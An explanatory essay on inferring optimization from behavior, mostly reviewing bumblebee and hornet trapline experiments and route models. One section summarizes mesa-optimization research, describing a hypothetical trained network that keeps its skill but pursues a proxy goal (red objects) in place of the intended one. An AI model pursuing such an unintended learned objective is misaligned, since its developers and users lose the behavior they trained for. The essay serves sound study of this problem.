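# Inferring optimization from behavior, from foraging animals to neural networks

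## What does it mean to say that a bee or a network optimizes?

Biologists and AI researchers both study systems that seem to optimize, meaning that their behavior comes close to the best possible result on some measure, such as distance flown or points scored. People in both fields disagree over how much this reveals about the process behind the behavior. A bumblebee may fly a short loop through its flowers because it compared several loops, or because it has a simple habit that works well in that meadow. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program does well. Such a network may get through a maze because it compares paths internally, or because training gave it a set of simple responses that work well.

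Lihoreau, Raine and colleagues (2012), in *Radar Tracking and Motion-Sensitive Cameras on Flowers*, arranged five artificial flowers in a regular pentagon in an English field and refilled them after each bout (one foraging trip from the nest and back). All seven bees they tested developed a trapline, a route that a forager repeats between refilling food sites. Each bee's favorite visiting order went once around the ring, clockwise or anticlockwise, and no other order is shorter.

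### Shortest tours and rules of thumb

Mathematicians call the bee's task the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every site once and returns to the start. The obvious method is to measure every tour and keep the shortest. With n flowers, a bee leaving the nest has n choices for the first flower, n − 1 for the second, and so on down to one. That makes n! (n factorial) visiting orders, which is 120 for five flowers and 3,628,800 for ten. A circuit has the same length in both directions, so the 120 orders make 60 different circuits.

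Sixty routes are few enough that the number alone does not rule out a bee comparing them all. But Lihoreau and colleagues point out that an animal, unlike a salesman who starts with a map, has to discover the sites and the paths between them by traveling. They and many others therefore suspect that animals use heuristics, simple decision rules that often give good results without comparing all the options.

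One of the two heuristics that come up throughout the research on routes is the nearest-neighbor rule, which is to always go to the closest site not yet visited. For example, a nest might be in the middle of a straight hedge, with one flower 10 meters to the east, another 40 meters to the east, and a third 12 meters to the west. A bee following the rule goes first to the flower at 10 meters. The western flower is now 22 meters away and the far eastern one 30, so the bee flies west, then east to the last flower, then home, for a total of 124 meters. If it had visited both eastern flowers before the western one, it would have flown 104 meters.

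The convex-hull rule is to go around the outer edge of the sites, fitting in the inner ones on the way. Teichroeb (2015), in *Vervet monkeys use paths consistent with context‐specific spatial movement heuristics*, describes it as a rubber band looped around the outermost points and then pulled in to each inner point wherever that stretches it least. For example, suppose a bee's nest is at the southwest corner of a square with 40-meter sides, with flowers at the other three corners and one more inside, 10 meters south of the middle of the northern side. The band around the corners measures 160 meters. Pulling the northern side down to the inner flower adds less than 5 meters, giving the shortest possible tour, about 165 meters. A bee on the nearest-neighbor rule would go to the inner flower first, because it is slightly closer to the nest than any corner, and would fly at least 178 meters.

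The hull rule can fail too, especially when the traveler doesn't have to return home. In *Vervet monkey (Chlorocebus pygerythrus) behavior in a multi-destination route*, Teichroeb and Smeltzer (2018) arranged six feeding platforms in a Z. From one end of the Z, the shortest path through all six is 16.94 meters, the best path that fits the hull rule is 19.92, and the nearest-neighbor path is 21.49. The Z is a conflict layout, meaning an arrangement of sites on which a given heuristic and the shortest route predict different choices. The pentagon is a poor conflict layout because the nest and all five flowers lie on the outer edge, so a bee that just follows the edge flies the shortest tour without comparing anything.

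### Three places where optimization can happen

If a bee flies the best route, some process has sorted good routes from bad ones, or good rules from bad ones. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished the possible processes with a series of imaginary creatures, which *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) revises. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures (after the psychologist B. F. Skinner) also learn by trial and error during their lives, repeating actions that worked and dropping those that did not. Popperian creatures (after the philosopher Karl Popper) can try out an action internally and reject it without performing it.

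The sorting may happen through selection over generations, improvement over trials, or search before acting. In improvement over trials, the system gets better by repeating what worked, without comparing plans before it acts. In search before acting, the system internally compares possible actions or plans by their expected results, then chooses one.

Three different processes could lead a bee to fly the shortest route around five flowers arranged in a pentagon. Ancestral bees that circled the edge of a flower patch may have brought home more nectar, and the habit may now be inborn. The bee may instead start out flying haphazardly, tend to repeat hops from short trips, and come to fly around the edge over some dozens of bouts. Or it may remember where the flowers are, compare the lengths of several circuits, and pick the shortest. A camera at each flower would record the same visiting order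 in all three cases.

The history of the bee's flights helps somewhat, because gradual improvement looks different from a good route on the first trip after the bee finds the last flower. Moving a flower also helps, but only partly. A bee that relies on trial and error will need several bouts to adjust, while a bee that searches among routes and a bee with an inborn hull rule can both switch as soon as they have found the new location. Telling those last two apart takes a conflict layout, in which they would fly different routes. In *Continuous Radar Tracking Illustrates the Development of Multi-destination Routes of Bumblebees*, Woodgate, Makinson and colleagues (2017) used a layout that set short hops against the shortest tour, and their bees favored the short hops.

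The three are not mutually exclusive. Godfrey-Smith treats the categories as nested, so that a Skinnerian animal is normally a Darwinian one as well, because natural selection produced the nervous system that does the learning. Training plays the role for a neural network that selection over generations plays for the bee. The procedure of training by reward looks more like an animal's trial and error, but training resembles evolution in that it shapes the system in advance, and can do so whether or not the finished system compares anything when it acts.

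### Why a behavior exists and how it works

Biologists have a standard way to keep these things apart. Ernst Mayr separated "ultimate" questions, about why organisms came to be the way they are, from "proximate" questions, about how their mechanisms work. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen expanded the pair to four in 1963. In *Tinbergen's four questions*, Nesse (2018) explains that the proximate questions concern a trait's mechanism and its development in the individual, while the evolutionary questions concern its history in the lineage and its adaptive significance, meaning how variations in it influenced fitness.

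Mayr's example was a warbler that left his New Hampshire porch and flew south on the night of August 25. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* explains the migration by the reproductive success of ancestors with the same heritable behavior. The bird need not have had any goal, let alone that of reproducing. Okasha (2022) makes the same point in *Goal Attributions in Biology* with honeybee workers, which eat eggs laid by other workers. Biologists sometimes write that the workers "want" the queen's offspring reared instead. This is reasonable shorthand for the behavior's function, but it misstates the cause, which Okasha attributes to hormones.

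According to *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026), many apparent disagreements in biology disappear once the parties notice that they are answering different questions from Tinbergen's list. Some of the argument over foraging animals can be resolved this way. The claim that bees fly short tours because short tours save energy is about adaptive significance, and it is compatible with every mechanism described above. But the dispute over whether a bee compares routes remains, because both sides are making claims about mechanism.

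Watching a behavior can easily mislead us about the mechanism behind it, because a simple rule can look like planning. Hunting spiders of the genus *Portia* make long detours around obstacles to reach prey, losing sight of it on the way, and they appear to scan the terrain before setting off. Okasha, drawing on work by the psychologist Louise Barrett, reports that experiments found the spider chooses its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, and that in its normal surroundings this rule of thumb takes it along the most direct route.

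Even where it is fair to speak of a behavior's goal, the goal may differ from the function. Freshwater plankton rise and sink over the day, and researchers can show that they are following light by shining artificial light on them. But constant light itself does little for plankton. Okasha suggests that the function, the benefit that natural selection favored, is probably something that goes along with light levels, such as avoiding predators. Following light brings that benefit in a lake, but plankton also follow artificial light when it doesn't.

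### Learned optimizers

The same distinction is more worrying in AI. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) separate what training optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. They coined the term "mesa-optimizer" for a learned optimizer, meaning a trained model that fits this definition.

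By this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, and its behavior does not settle the question. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle extremely well, but its designer did all the searching. Hubinger and colleagues thought most neural networks of 2019 were closer to bottle caps, because the optimization had happened during training and left the networks with finely tuned heuristics.

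Why would training ever produce something else? Their answer turns on variety, and they give it as a small model. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit cuts the set of remaining candidates in half. Training can supply P bits in all. The system will face N different situations, each of which calls for its own policy. Let x be the number of bits of search that the trained system does for itself when it meets a situation, and f(x) the training effort it takes to build a system capable of that. Whatever training effort is left over must stretch across all N situations, so each of them receives a total of

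$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose every bit of search ability requires 50 bits of training, so that f(x) = 50x. The total is then P/N + x(1 − 50/N), and building in search increases the total when N is greater than 50. A lineage of bees could in principle inherit a route if its flowers never moved, but not if it constantly met new meadows. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and they list considerations that weigh against search. For instance, if training penalizes slow computation, it will favor ready-made heuristics over search.

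Hubinger and colleagues worry about the objective that a learned optimizer might end up with. Programmers specify the objective used in training, but they do not specify the one inside the learned optimizer, which is whatever produced good results during training. For example, a network might be trained to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. Reaching the door and reaching something red would then earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, the network may go to the door, fail to reach anything, or navigate expertly to the red objects. The last outcome is the one that worries them, because the network has kept its skill in the new maze but is not pursuing the intended goal. They compare this to people, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who sometimes use their ability to plan to avoid having children.

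The behavior in the maze example does not require search. A network with only a reflex for steering toward red would also end up at the red objects, much as the plankton end up following the lamp. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent pursuit of a bad objective. The reason to single out search is that a searcher can work out new ways to reach its goal as it goes. A system that compares paths finds a way around a wall, while a network with only reflexes gets stuck at the first wall its reflexes don't cover.

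### Steering without search

Abram Demski (2019) objected in *Selection vs Control* that this definition covers only half of what people mean by optimization. In what Demski calls selection, a process can produce any candidate, get feedback on how good it is, and try again. Only the final output matters. Natural selection and network training are examples. In control, a system gets one attempt and has to steer it well, as a heat-seeking missile does when it corrects its path in flight.

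Demski arranges examples by how agent-like they seem. A bottle cap neither senses nor acts, while a thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat, achieving a good deal in a difficult environment with no target written down inside it. A missile may add a simple model of where its target is. A chess program is a controller, since every move in the game counts, but it also uses selection internally when it examines many moves before playing one. Only the chess program meets the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, but Demski thinks things become agent-like somewhat earlier in the series. A powerful controller without any search could still do serious harm, though not through an explicitly reasoned plot.

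A bee in flight is a controller whatever happens in its brain, and the question about planning is whether selection happens inside that controller. Improvement over trials is harder to place in either of Demski's categories, selection and control. The bee tries out many routes, which sounds like selection, but it loses energy and time on every bad one. For that reason, Demski counts a similar problem, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts, as control. Demski also grants that the distinction has no precise formal statement and may separate two ways of analyzing a system better than two kinds of system.

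Selection can also be hard to find inside a trained network because it may not be in any one place. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a 2022 training program for alignment researchers, compares networks to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster is probably not searching a tree of possible moves, but relying on intuitions shaped by years of such searches. With a little more time, the grandmaster would mix some real lookahead with many skipped steps. The essay argues that many networks pass information through a fixed number of layers, each used once, so repeating a search step would require another copy of the same machinery in a later layer. A stack of heuristics with some search mixed in makes better use of the space. This argument applies to a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back, as current models routinely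 do, can repeat a step without another copy of the machinery.

If that is right, search comes in degrees, for the bee as well. Even a bee following the nearest-neighbor rule compares five distances at the first step. A bee that looked two flowers ahead would compare 20 partial routes, and one that looked three ahead would compare 60. Looking four ahead would mean comparing all 120 tours, because only one flower would be left for the last stop. Most people would say that a bee looking four flowers ahead is planning and would hesitate to say so of one following the nearest-neighbor rule, but these counts don't show where planning begins. Partly for this reason, some researchers have tried to put goal-directedness (the degree to which a system's behavior is explained by its pursuing a goal) on a numerical scale.

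## How close to the shortest route do bees fly?

Researchers have measured how close bees' routes come to the shortest possible route, which is a simpler property than goal-directedness. They can record the order in which a bee visits the flowers and check whether any other order would be shorter. They can also add up the straight-line distances between all the bee's stops, including return visits to flowers it has already emptied, or use radar to measure how far the bee actually flew. These measures can give very different results. For example, a bee can visit the flowers in the best order and still fly much farther than it needs to.

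### Seven bees around a pentagon

In the field pentagon, Lihoreau and colleagues put the flowers 50 meters apart, too far for a bee at one flower to see the next. Each flower held a fifth of what the bee could carry, so the bee had to visit all five to fill up. Each bee foraged alone for about seven hours and made 29 bouts on average. The bees took about eight bouts to find all five flowers, and about 18 to first visit them in the order that became their trapline.

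Four bees ended up going clockwise and three anticlockwise. Those are two of the 120 possible orders, so a bee that chose a favorite order at random would have a 1 in 60 chance of choosing one of them. It is clearly not luck that all seven did. However, Lihoreau and colleagues define a bee's trapline as the complete order it used most often, ignoring return visits. The bees used theirs on only 27% of bouts, partly because many early bouts came before they had found every flower. By the end of training, six of the seven were flying their trapline at least three times in a row.

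The bees look less efficient in the radar data than in the camera data. On their final bouts, the five bees that the team tracked flew 458 meters on average, 47% farther than the shortest route of 311.8 meters. That is still much less than the 1,953 meters flown by the one inexperienced bee whose first bout the team tracked.

The bigger problem with the pentagon is that the nearest-neighbor rule can also produce the shortest route. A bee following the rule starts at one of the two flowers closest to the nest. The next flower around the ring and the other flower near the nest are then both 50 meters away, so the rule allows either. If the bee flies to the next flower around the ring, the rule takes it the rest of the way around and home by the shortest route. If it flies to the other flower near the nest, it goes around the ring the opposite way and ends with a long flight home, which makes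 the trip about 16% longer. A bee that broke the tie at random would fly a shortest route half the time, compared with 1 time in 60 for a bee that visited the flowers in random order. Seven out of seven is better than random tie-breaking would predict, but a slight preference for the next flower around the ring would be enough to explain it.

Lihoreau and colleagues argue that the rule cannot fully explain the bees' routes. On 52% of the bouts in which a bee visited all five flowers, it made at least one hop that skipped a neighboring flower. This is good evidence about how the bees behaved while learning, but weaker evidence about their finished routes, because once a bee's trapline was stable, all of its hops between flowers were to neighbors.

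### Layouts that punish short hops

In a conflict layout, always flying to the nearest unvisited flower doesn't produce the shortest route. Lihoreau, Chittka and colleagues (2011) used one in *Bees do not use nearest-neighbour rules for optimization of multi-location routes*, placing six flowers in an indoor room of about 9 by 7 meters. The shortest tour was 24.6 meters and the nearest-neighbor route was 33.8 meters. Eight bees made 80 bouts each, and six ended up with a shortest order as their most common route.

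Over all 640 bouts, the bees flew one of the two shortest orders 21.4% of the time and the nearest-neighbor order on only two bouts (0.31%). Bees choosing at random among the 720 possible orders of six flowers would fly one of the shortest orders on 0.28% of bouts and the nearest-neighbor order on 0.14%. The bees therefore flew the shortest orders about 77 times as often as chance would predict.

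A bee that went to the nearest flower at only 60% of its choices would still complete the whole nearest-neighbor route on about 8% of bouts, because it has just five choices to make before only one flower is left. The test could therefore detect a bee that followed the rule most of the time, and the title's claim seems right for this layout.

It does not follow that the bees compared routes. The shortest tour ran around the outer edge of the flowers, and seven of the eight bees had a clear habit of going around in one direction. A bee that leaves each flower in roughly the direction it was already flying will tend to trace the edge without comparing anything. Lihoreau and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and they suggest the convex-hull rule as a candidate for future tests. (They found no sign that the bees were simply following the walls of the room.)

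They also looked at bouts that began at the wrong flower, meaning one that is neither first nor last on the shortest tour. The bees did not then visit the remaining flowers in the best order. A bee that compared the remaining routes ought to do this, although a bee that starts at the wrong flower may not have learned the layout yet.

The distances are also worse than the visiting orders suggest. In the last ten bouts, the straight lines between stops added up to 38.4 meters on average, 56% more than the shortest tour. That is down from 65.4 meters in the first ten bouts, but it is longer than the 33.8 meters a bee would fly by following the supposedly inferior nearest-neighbor rule without returning to empty flowers.

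Ohashi, Thomson and D'Souza (2007) had studied the same conflict at a smaller scale in *Trapline foraging by bumble bees*. They used three layouts, each with ten flowers less than a meter apart. In one, a bee flying straight ahead would come to the nearest flower. In another, it had to turn to reach the nearest flower, and in the remaining one, distance and direction were unrelated. Reynolds, Lihoreau and Chittka (2013) give the results in *A Simple Iterative Model Accurately Captures Complex Trapline Formation by Bumblebees*:

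| Relation between short hops and straight flight | Bees that settled on a shortest route |
|---|---|
| They agree | 3 of 6 |
| They are unrelated | 1 of 5 |
| They conflict | 0 of 5 |

With ten flowers, even one bee settling on a shortest order is very unlikely to be luck. The difference between layouts is less certain because so few bees were tested. If it made no difference whether short hops and straight flight agreed or conflicted, all three successes among those eleven bees would still fall in the group of six about one time in eight.

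Ohashi and colleagues found that bees preferred short hops to straight flight, and that this preference changed little. They also found that with experience, the bees' routes became more repeatable and more efficient than a combination of simple hop-by-hop rules would predict. They concluded that the bees were relying on memory, which is a weaker claim than saying that the bees were comparing routes.

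Buatois, Mailly and colleagues (2024) used a computer program to place flowers so that the shortest route and the nearest-neighbor route differed as much as their room allowed. In *A comparative analysis of foraging route development by bumblebees and honey bees*, they scored each bout by squaring the number of different flowers visited, dividing by the distance traveled, and then dividing by the same figure for the shortest route. A bout that visits every flower by the shortest route scores 1. On the last of 30 bouts with four flowers, bumblebees averaged 0.82 and honey bees 0.54.

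Even a bee with no sense of distance would score well above 0. The shortest route that visited all four flowers once was 13.41 meters and the longest was 20.27, so any such route scores at least 0.66. The bumblebees were about halfway between the longest route and the shortest. The honey bees did worse than the longest route, mainly because they kept going back to flowers they had emptied. On a six-flower layout, only the bumblebees developed a route through all the flowers.

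### Where the savings came from

Woodgate and colleagues tested the same conflict outdoors. Like the field pentagon, their layout had five flowers and a shortest tour that went around the outer edge, and the two tours were about the same length. But to fly the shortest tour in the new layout, a bee had to pass up two short hops, including one of 25 meters between the two flowers closest to the nest. The researchers tracked six bees by radar on every bout, up to 61 bouts for a single bee.

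Two bees never found the farthest flower. Of the other four, only one ever flew the shortest order. It did so on 15 of its 47 bouts, whereas random orders would produce less than one. One bee in four is still far fewer than seven out of seven, presumably because of the layout.

The result also suggests that the arrangement of the flowers matters more than the distance between them, though distance may matter too. This counts against a popular explanation for why some bees do better than others. Lihoreau and colleagues suggested that bees are more motivated to find short routes when flowers are far apart, because a bad route then wastes more energy. In support of this, Reynolds and colleagues report that bees in a pentagon with 5-meter sides took at least 34 bouts to settle on a shortest route, compared with around 26 in the field. But the bees that Woodgate and colleagues tracked flew hundreds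 of meters per trip and mostly failed to find the shortest route, whereas most bees tested indoors on the six-flower layout found it.

Despite this, the tracked bees became much more efficient. Four of them made enough bouts for a comparison between the start and the end of their first day:

| Average per bout | First five bouts | Last five bouts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance flown | 1,016 m | 539 m |
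| Straight-line length of the visiting order | 418 m | 429 m |
| Straightness of flights between stops (1 is perfectly straight) | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Duration | 19 minutes | 7 minutes |

The bees almost halved the distance they flew, but not by visiting the flowers in an order that made the route shorter. On average, 69% of the reduction came from exploring less. Woodgate and colleagues define exploration as flights that went more than 50 meters from every flower the bee had found so far. The bees also flew straighter between flowers.

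This comparison may be a little unfair to the bees. None of them found the farthest flower on its first bout, and those that did find it took four to six bouts. So the 418 meters at the start often covers four flowers or fewer, while the 429 meters at the end more often covers five. Adding the most distant flower without making the route noticeably longer is some improvement.

Woodgate and colleagues also scored how closely each visiting order resembled the shortest one. This score rose from 0.44 to 0.55 over the day, while the length of the orders stayed the same. An order can share more of its sequence with the shortest one without being shorter itself, so a researcher who looked only at this score would have concluded that the bees were optimizing their routes.

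The bees flew to the closest location on 56% of legs, compared with the 20% expected from a random choice among the five other locations. Their routes never became completely fixed. Each of the four bees that found every flower visited the flowers in the same order three times in a row, after 17 to 34 bouts, but later varied the order. If return visits to empty flowers count as part of the route, no bee ever flew the same route twice in a row.

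A bee can fly much less far by learning where the flowers are and no longer searching elsewhere. It needs memory to do this, but it does not need to compare routes. Experiments that report only the total distance cannot distinguish this improvement from a better choice of route.

### Adding, removing and enriching flowers

Researchers can also learn how bees choose their routes by moving the flowers. In 1971 the ecologist Daniel Janzen suggested that traplining bees visit plants in the order they first discovered them. Lihoreau, Chittka and Raine (2010) tested this in *Travel Optimization by Foraging Bumblebees*. They gave eleven bees four flowers in a single patch, then moved three of the flowers one at a time, with 20 foraging bouts for each arrangement. In the final arrangement, visiting the flowers in order of discovery meant flying 33.5 meters, while the shortest route was 22.2 meters.

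In the final arrangement, the bees used the discovery order on only 2.7% of bouts and one of the two shortest orders on 37.7%. Four flowers can be visited in 24 orders, so chance would give 4.2% and 8.3%. Lihoreau and colleagues had left the bees' scent marks on the flowers, expecting the marks to help the bees keep to the discovery order. So bees rearrange their routes when they find new flowers, but with so few possible orders and 20 bouts, they could have found the shortest ones by trial and error.

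The improvement was not very stable, either. On the first day, about 80% of the bees flew a shortest order more often than any other. When the team tested ten of them again the next day, this fell to 40%. Every bee also tried at least one route it had not flown the day before.

In the field pentagon, Lihoreau and colleagues removed the farthest flower once the bees had settled on their routes, and put a new one 50 meters from two of the remaining flowers. They tracked three bees for eight bouts each. The bees kept following their old route, including the stop where the removed flower had been. On the first bout after the change, the average distance flown rose from 456 to 971 meters. Four flowers were not enough to fill a bee, so the bees often flew the whole circuit a second time, and sometimes a third, before going home.

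Lihoreau and colleagues see the visits to the empty spot as support for the view that bees rely on learned flight routes rather than a map they could use to quickly work out a new route, but the visits are not strong evidence for this.

Flowers refill with nectar, so even a bee with a mental map would have reason to check a place where it had found food on most of its recent trips.

One of the three bees found the new flower on its first bout after the change, and by its third bout it was visiting the flower at the best point in its order. A bee fitting the new flower into its old order at random would have had a one in five chance of choosing that point. We would expect a bee that compares routes or follows the convex-hull rule to adjust this quickly, but the evidence comes from only one bee, since the other two never found the new flower.

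The most informative change was to make one flower richer than the others. In *Trade-off between travel distance and prioritization of high-reward sites in traplining bumblebees*, Lihoreau, Chittka and colleagues (2011) first let 15 bees make 40 foraging bouts each among five equally rewarding flowers, arranged in a pentagon indoors. The bees flew a shortest route on 37% of these bouts. Five flowers can be visited in 120 orders. For the ten bees whose nest was outside the pentagon, two of these orders are shortest, so a bee choosing at random would fly a shortest route 1.7% of the time. For the other five, whose nest was in the center, ten orders tie for shortest because a bee can start at any flower and go either way around, which raises the chance rate to 8.3%.

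For the next 40 bouts, one flower held six times as much sugar water as each of the others. The team chose the rich flower so that going there first would cost some bees more than others, assuming that each bee kept circling in its usual direction:

| Extra distance to visit the rich flower first | What the bees' most common route became |
|---|---|
| None | All five bees started with the rich flower |
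| 18% | All five bees started with the rich flower |
| 42% | All five bees kept their old route |

These bees were evidently responding to more than distance. Those that accepted the 18% detour would score worse than before on any measure based on the shortest route, though they had an understandable reason for changing their behavior. Going to the rich flower first did not help them in this experiment, since they still had to visit all five flowers to fill up. Lihoreau and colleagues suggest that it would help in nature, where a bee might fill up sooner or get to the nectar before a competitor.

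The bees that took the 18% detour could have visited the rich flower first without flying any farther than before. They had been visiting it last, so they only needed to fly their old circuit backward. None of them switched to this route, though a bee that freely compared whole routes should have found it easily.

Lihoreau and colleagues suggest that bees fail because they learn each flight between two flowers separately and in one direction, so reversing the circuit means learning every flight again. The failure is some of the best evidence in these experiments against the idea that bees choose freely among all possible routes. They may still compare a smaller set of routes made up of flights they already know.

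### How common strict traplines are

All these experiments gave animals a few flowers that refilled reliably, usually with no competitors. In *How pollinator movement patterns emerge from the interaction between cognition and the environment*, Mailly, Riotte-Lambert and Lihoreau (2025) reviewed 53 articles on repeated foraging routes in pollinators and other animals, including monkeys and large herbivores. They divided the articles into 86 sub-studies, one for each set of conditions. They rated 19% of the sub-studies as showing strict traplining, in which the animal repeatedly visits all the sites in the same order. The share rose to 47% when they included flexible traplining, which allows some variation.

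Even 19% may be too high. An animal could qualify by repeating a route three times in a row, as the bees tracked by Woodgate and colleagues did before varying their routes. A sub-study could also qualify if its authors mentioned a trapline without giving details. Mailly and colleagues found that observational studies relying on descriptions got higher ratings than studies that measured repetition statistically, and concluded that the descriptive studies overestimate how perfect traplines are. The ratings also concern only repetition, so an animal could rate highly while repeating an inefficient route.

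How repetitive a route seems also depends on what one compares it with. In *Male bumblebees sustain mate-seeking by adjusting foraging to environmental conditions*, Rossi, Doussot and colleagues (2026) studied 51 male bumblebees in a flight cage with six artificial flowers and six branches for scent-marking. Males leave the nest for good and divide their time between feeding and looking for mates. The team compared the repetition in the males' movements with that of simulated bees, some following simple rules and others moving at random.

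The males' movements were clearly not random. But when the flowers and branches were close together, the males' repetition was statistically indistinguishable from that of simulated bees that always went to the nearest flower or branch. When they were spread out, it matched a looser rule of going somewhere nearby. The team found no strong evidence that the males had developed routes, but could easily have concluded that they had if it had compared them only with random movement.

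Hornets seem to prefer short hops much as bees do. In *Trapline foraging by nectar-collecting hornets*, Lacombrade, Abenis and colleagues (2025) tested wild Japanese yellow hornets on four artificial flowers, with 30 bouts planned for each hornet. For five hornets, the flowers formed a square with 4-meter sides, where short hops lead to the shortest route. These hornets used a shortest order on 51% of bouts. At most 8 of the 24 possible orders go along three sides of the square, so a hornet that visited each flower once in random order would do this no more than a third of the time. Four of the five hornets did it on at least seven of their last ten bouts. Any one hornet would do that by chance about one time in fifty.

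Lacombrade and colleagues also designed a conflict layout, a long diamond of flowers with 12-meter sides, and tested three other hornets on it. These hornets visited the flowers in what the team counted as the shortest order on 30% of bouts, and none settled on a stable route. Over the 30 bouts, the share of their hops that went to the nearest unvisited flower rose from 51% to 77%. In the last five bouts, their routes averaged 17% longer than the optimum, compared with 2% for the hornets in the square.

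Three hornets is a very small sample, and the diamond may not have posed much of a conflict. Lacombrade and colleagues give 36 meters, the length of three sides, as the shortest route. But going by the flowers' positions, a hornet that flew from one end of the diamond to the other through the two middle flowers would cover only about 30 meters. Whether that shortens the whole trip depends on where the hornet flies in from and returns to, and the team knew the directions of the nests but not their exact locations.

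## Which rules could produce the bees' routes?

Researchers have proposed several rules that could lead an inexperienced bee to develop a short, regular route. To test a rule, they simulate bees that follow it among flowers laid out as in a real experiment, then compare the simulated visits with the recorded ones. If a simple rule reproduces what the real bees did, the recordings alone do not show that the bees did anything more complicated.

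### Three rules that fail

Lihoreau and colleagues tested three existing rules against the routes of seven bees in the field pentagon. The nearest-neighbor rule could not explain why the bees so often skipped a neighboring flower while they were learning. Janzen's suggestion, that bees visit flowers in the order they discovered them, did worse. None of the bees settled on its order of discovery, and no bee's trapline resembled that order more than chance would predict. The order of discovery also did not predict whether a bee would settle on a clockwise or anticlockwise route.

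They also tried random reshuffling, a standard method in computing. The simulated bee picks a few flowers at random, shuffles the order in which it visits them, and keeps the new order if the route is shorter. It needs around 100 bouts to find a shortest route, while the real bees took about 18.

Real bees clearly prefer nearby flowers and the reshuffling bee does not, so comparing them does not show that real bees must learn from their earlier routes in some cleverer way. In the pentagon, that preference makes the shortest routes much more likely. Suppose a bee knows all five flowers, never returns to an empty one, and is a quarter as likely to choose a flower that is twice as far away. It would fly one of the two shortest orders on about one in nine bouts, without learning anything from one bout to the next. Real bees first flew their trapline about nine bouts after they had found all five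 flowers. A preference for short hops is therefore enough to explain how soon the bees found a shortest route, but not why they then kept repeating it.

### A model that compares whole routes

Lihoreau and colleagues therefore wrote their own model, in which a bee gradually comes to favor the flights that made up its best routes. I​n what follows, a link is a direct flight from one place (the nest or a flower) to another, in one direction. The model has six assumptions:

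1. The bee can tell the flowers' locations apart.
2. On its first bout, it has some chance of using any link.
3. That chance is higher for the nearest place (0.6) than for places farther away (0.1).
4. After each bout, the bee adds up the straight-line distances between its stops.
5. If it visited every flower, it compares this total with the shortest total it remembers.
6. If the new total is shorter, it multiplies the probability of every link in the new route by a fixed factor, which is 2 in the simulations of the field pentagon.

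Reynolds and colleagues changed two details. In their version, the starting probabilities fall with the square of the distance, and a route that equals the shortest so far also counts. The second change is important for stability because, if only a strictly shorter route counted, the bee would strengthen the best route only once, when it first flew it.

For example, Lihoreau and colleagues illustrate a bee whose best order so far changes from 1-2-3-5-4 to 1-3-2-4-5 and then to 1-2-3-4-5. In the field pentagon these routes are about 392, 374 and 312 meters long. The 374-meter route includes the link from flower 2 to flower 4. Suppose the bee had a 0.1 chance of using that link when leaving flower 2, and a 0.9 chance of going somewhere else. Doubling the 0.1 to 0.2 makes the probabilities add up to 1.1, so the model rescales them to add up to 1. The link's probability is then 0.2/1.1, or about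 0.18.

More generally, if a link starts with probability p and the bee strengthens it k times by a factor f, without strengthening any other link from the same place, its probability becomes

$$p_k = \frac{f^k p}{f^k p + 1 - p}.$$

After three doublings, the link from flower 2 to flower 4 would have a probability of 0.8/1.7, or about 0.47. But once the bee finds the 312-meter route, which goes from flower 2 to flower 3, it strengthens that link instead, and rescaling makes the link to flower 4 less likely again.

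Most of this builds on known abilities. Bees track the direction and distance they have flown (path integration) and can remember the way to a feeding site. The new assumption is that a bee adds up the distances for a whole bout, remembers the lowest total, and compares later bouts with it.

### How good is the fit?

Lihoreau and colleagues compared their bees with 1,000 simulated runs on six measures, such as the number of bouts before a stable route and the similarity between one route and the next. For each measure, they calculated how often a simulated bee would do at least as well as the real one. They would have rejected the model if this figure had been below 5%, but the lowest for any bee was 24%. They describe the result as full agreement.

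Failing to reject a model using data from seven bees is weak evidence that the model is right. For three of the measures, the test could hardly have rejected the model, because the team averaged the probabilities over all of a bee's bouts. That average could drop below 5% only if the bee outdid nearly all the simulated bees on nearly every bout.

The model also appears to learn too fast. For each of the six real bees that settled on a route, at least 92% of simulated bees settled as soon or sooner. If the model were accurate, the chance of all six bees falling in the slowest tenth would be about one in a million. On average, the real bees took 30 bouts to reach a stable route, while the model predicts 20 to 25.

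There is some direct evidence that bees favor links from short routes. Lihoreau and colleagues found that a bee was more likely to reuse a link on its next bout if the route it had just flown was close to the shortest possible. However, a bee that never measured the length of its routes could easily show the same pattern, because bees' routes become both shorter and more repetitive with practice, and short routes consist mostly of short hops, which bees prefer anyway.

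Reynolds and colleagues then applied the model to other experiments. In the field, it matched the bees when the strengthening factor was between about 1.5 and 4. When they tried a factor of 2 on bees in an indoor pentagon with 5-meter sides, they had to reject the model because it got the number of different routes wrong. It fit when they lowered the factor to about 1.1. This is a big change, as we can see from a link that starts at 0.1:

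| Times the bee strengthens the link | Probability with a factor of 2 | Probability with a factor of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.22 |

They interpret the factor as the bees' motivation to shorten their routes, which would be stronger in the field. That may be true, but they did not measure motivation separately. They chose the factor that made the model fit, so the fit cannot be evidence for this interpretation.

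The lower factor also has a drawback. Reynolds and colleagues plot the visits of one indoor bee whose routes gradually became more alike. The model reproduces this with a factor of 2 but not with 1.1, even though 1.1 does better on their statistical test. A model whose routes vary a lot is hard to reject, whether or not it learns the way a bee does. With either factor, the model does not reproduce the bee's occasional bouts on a completely different route.

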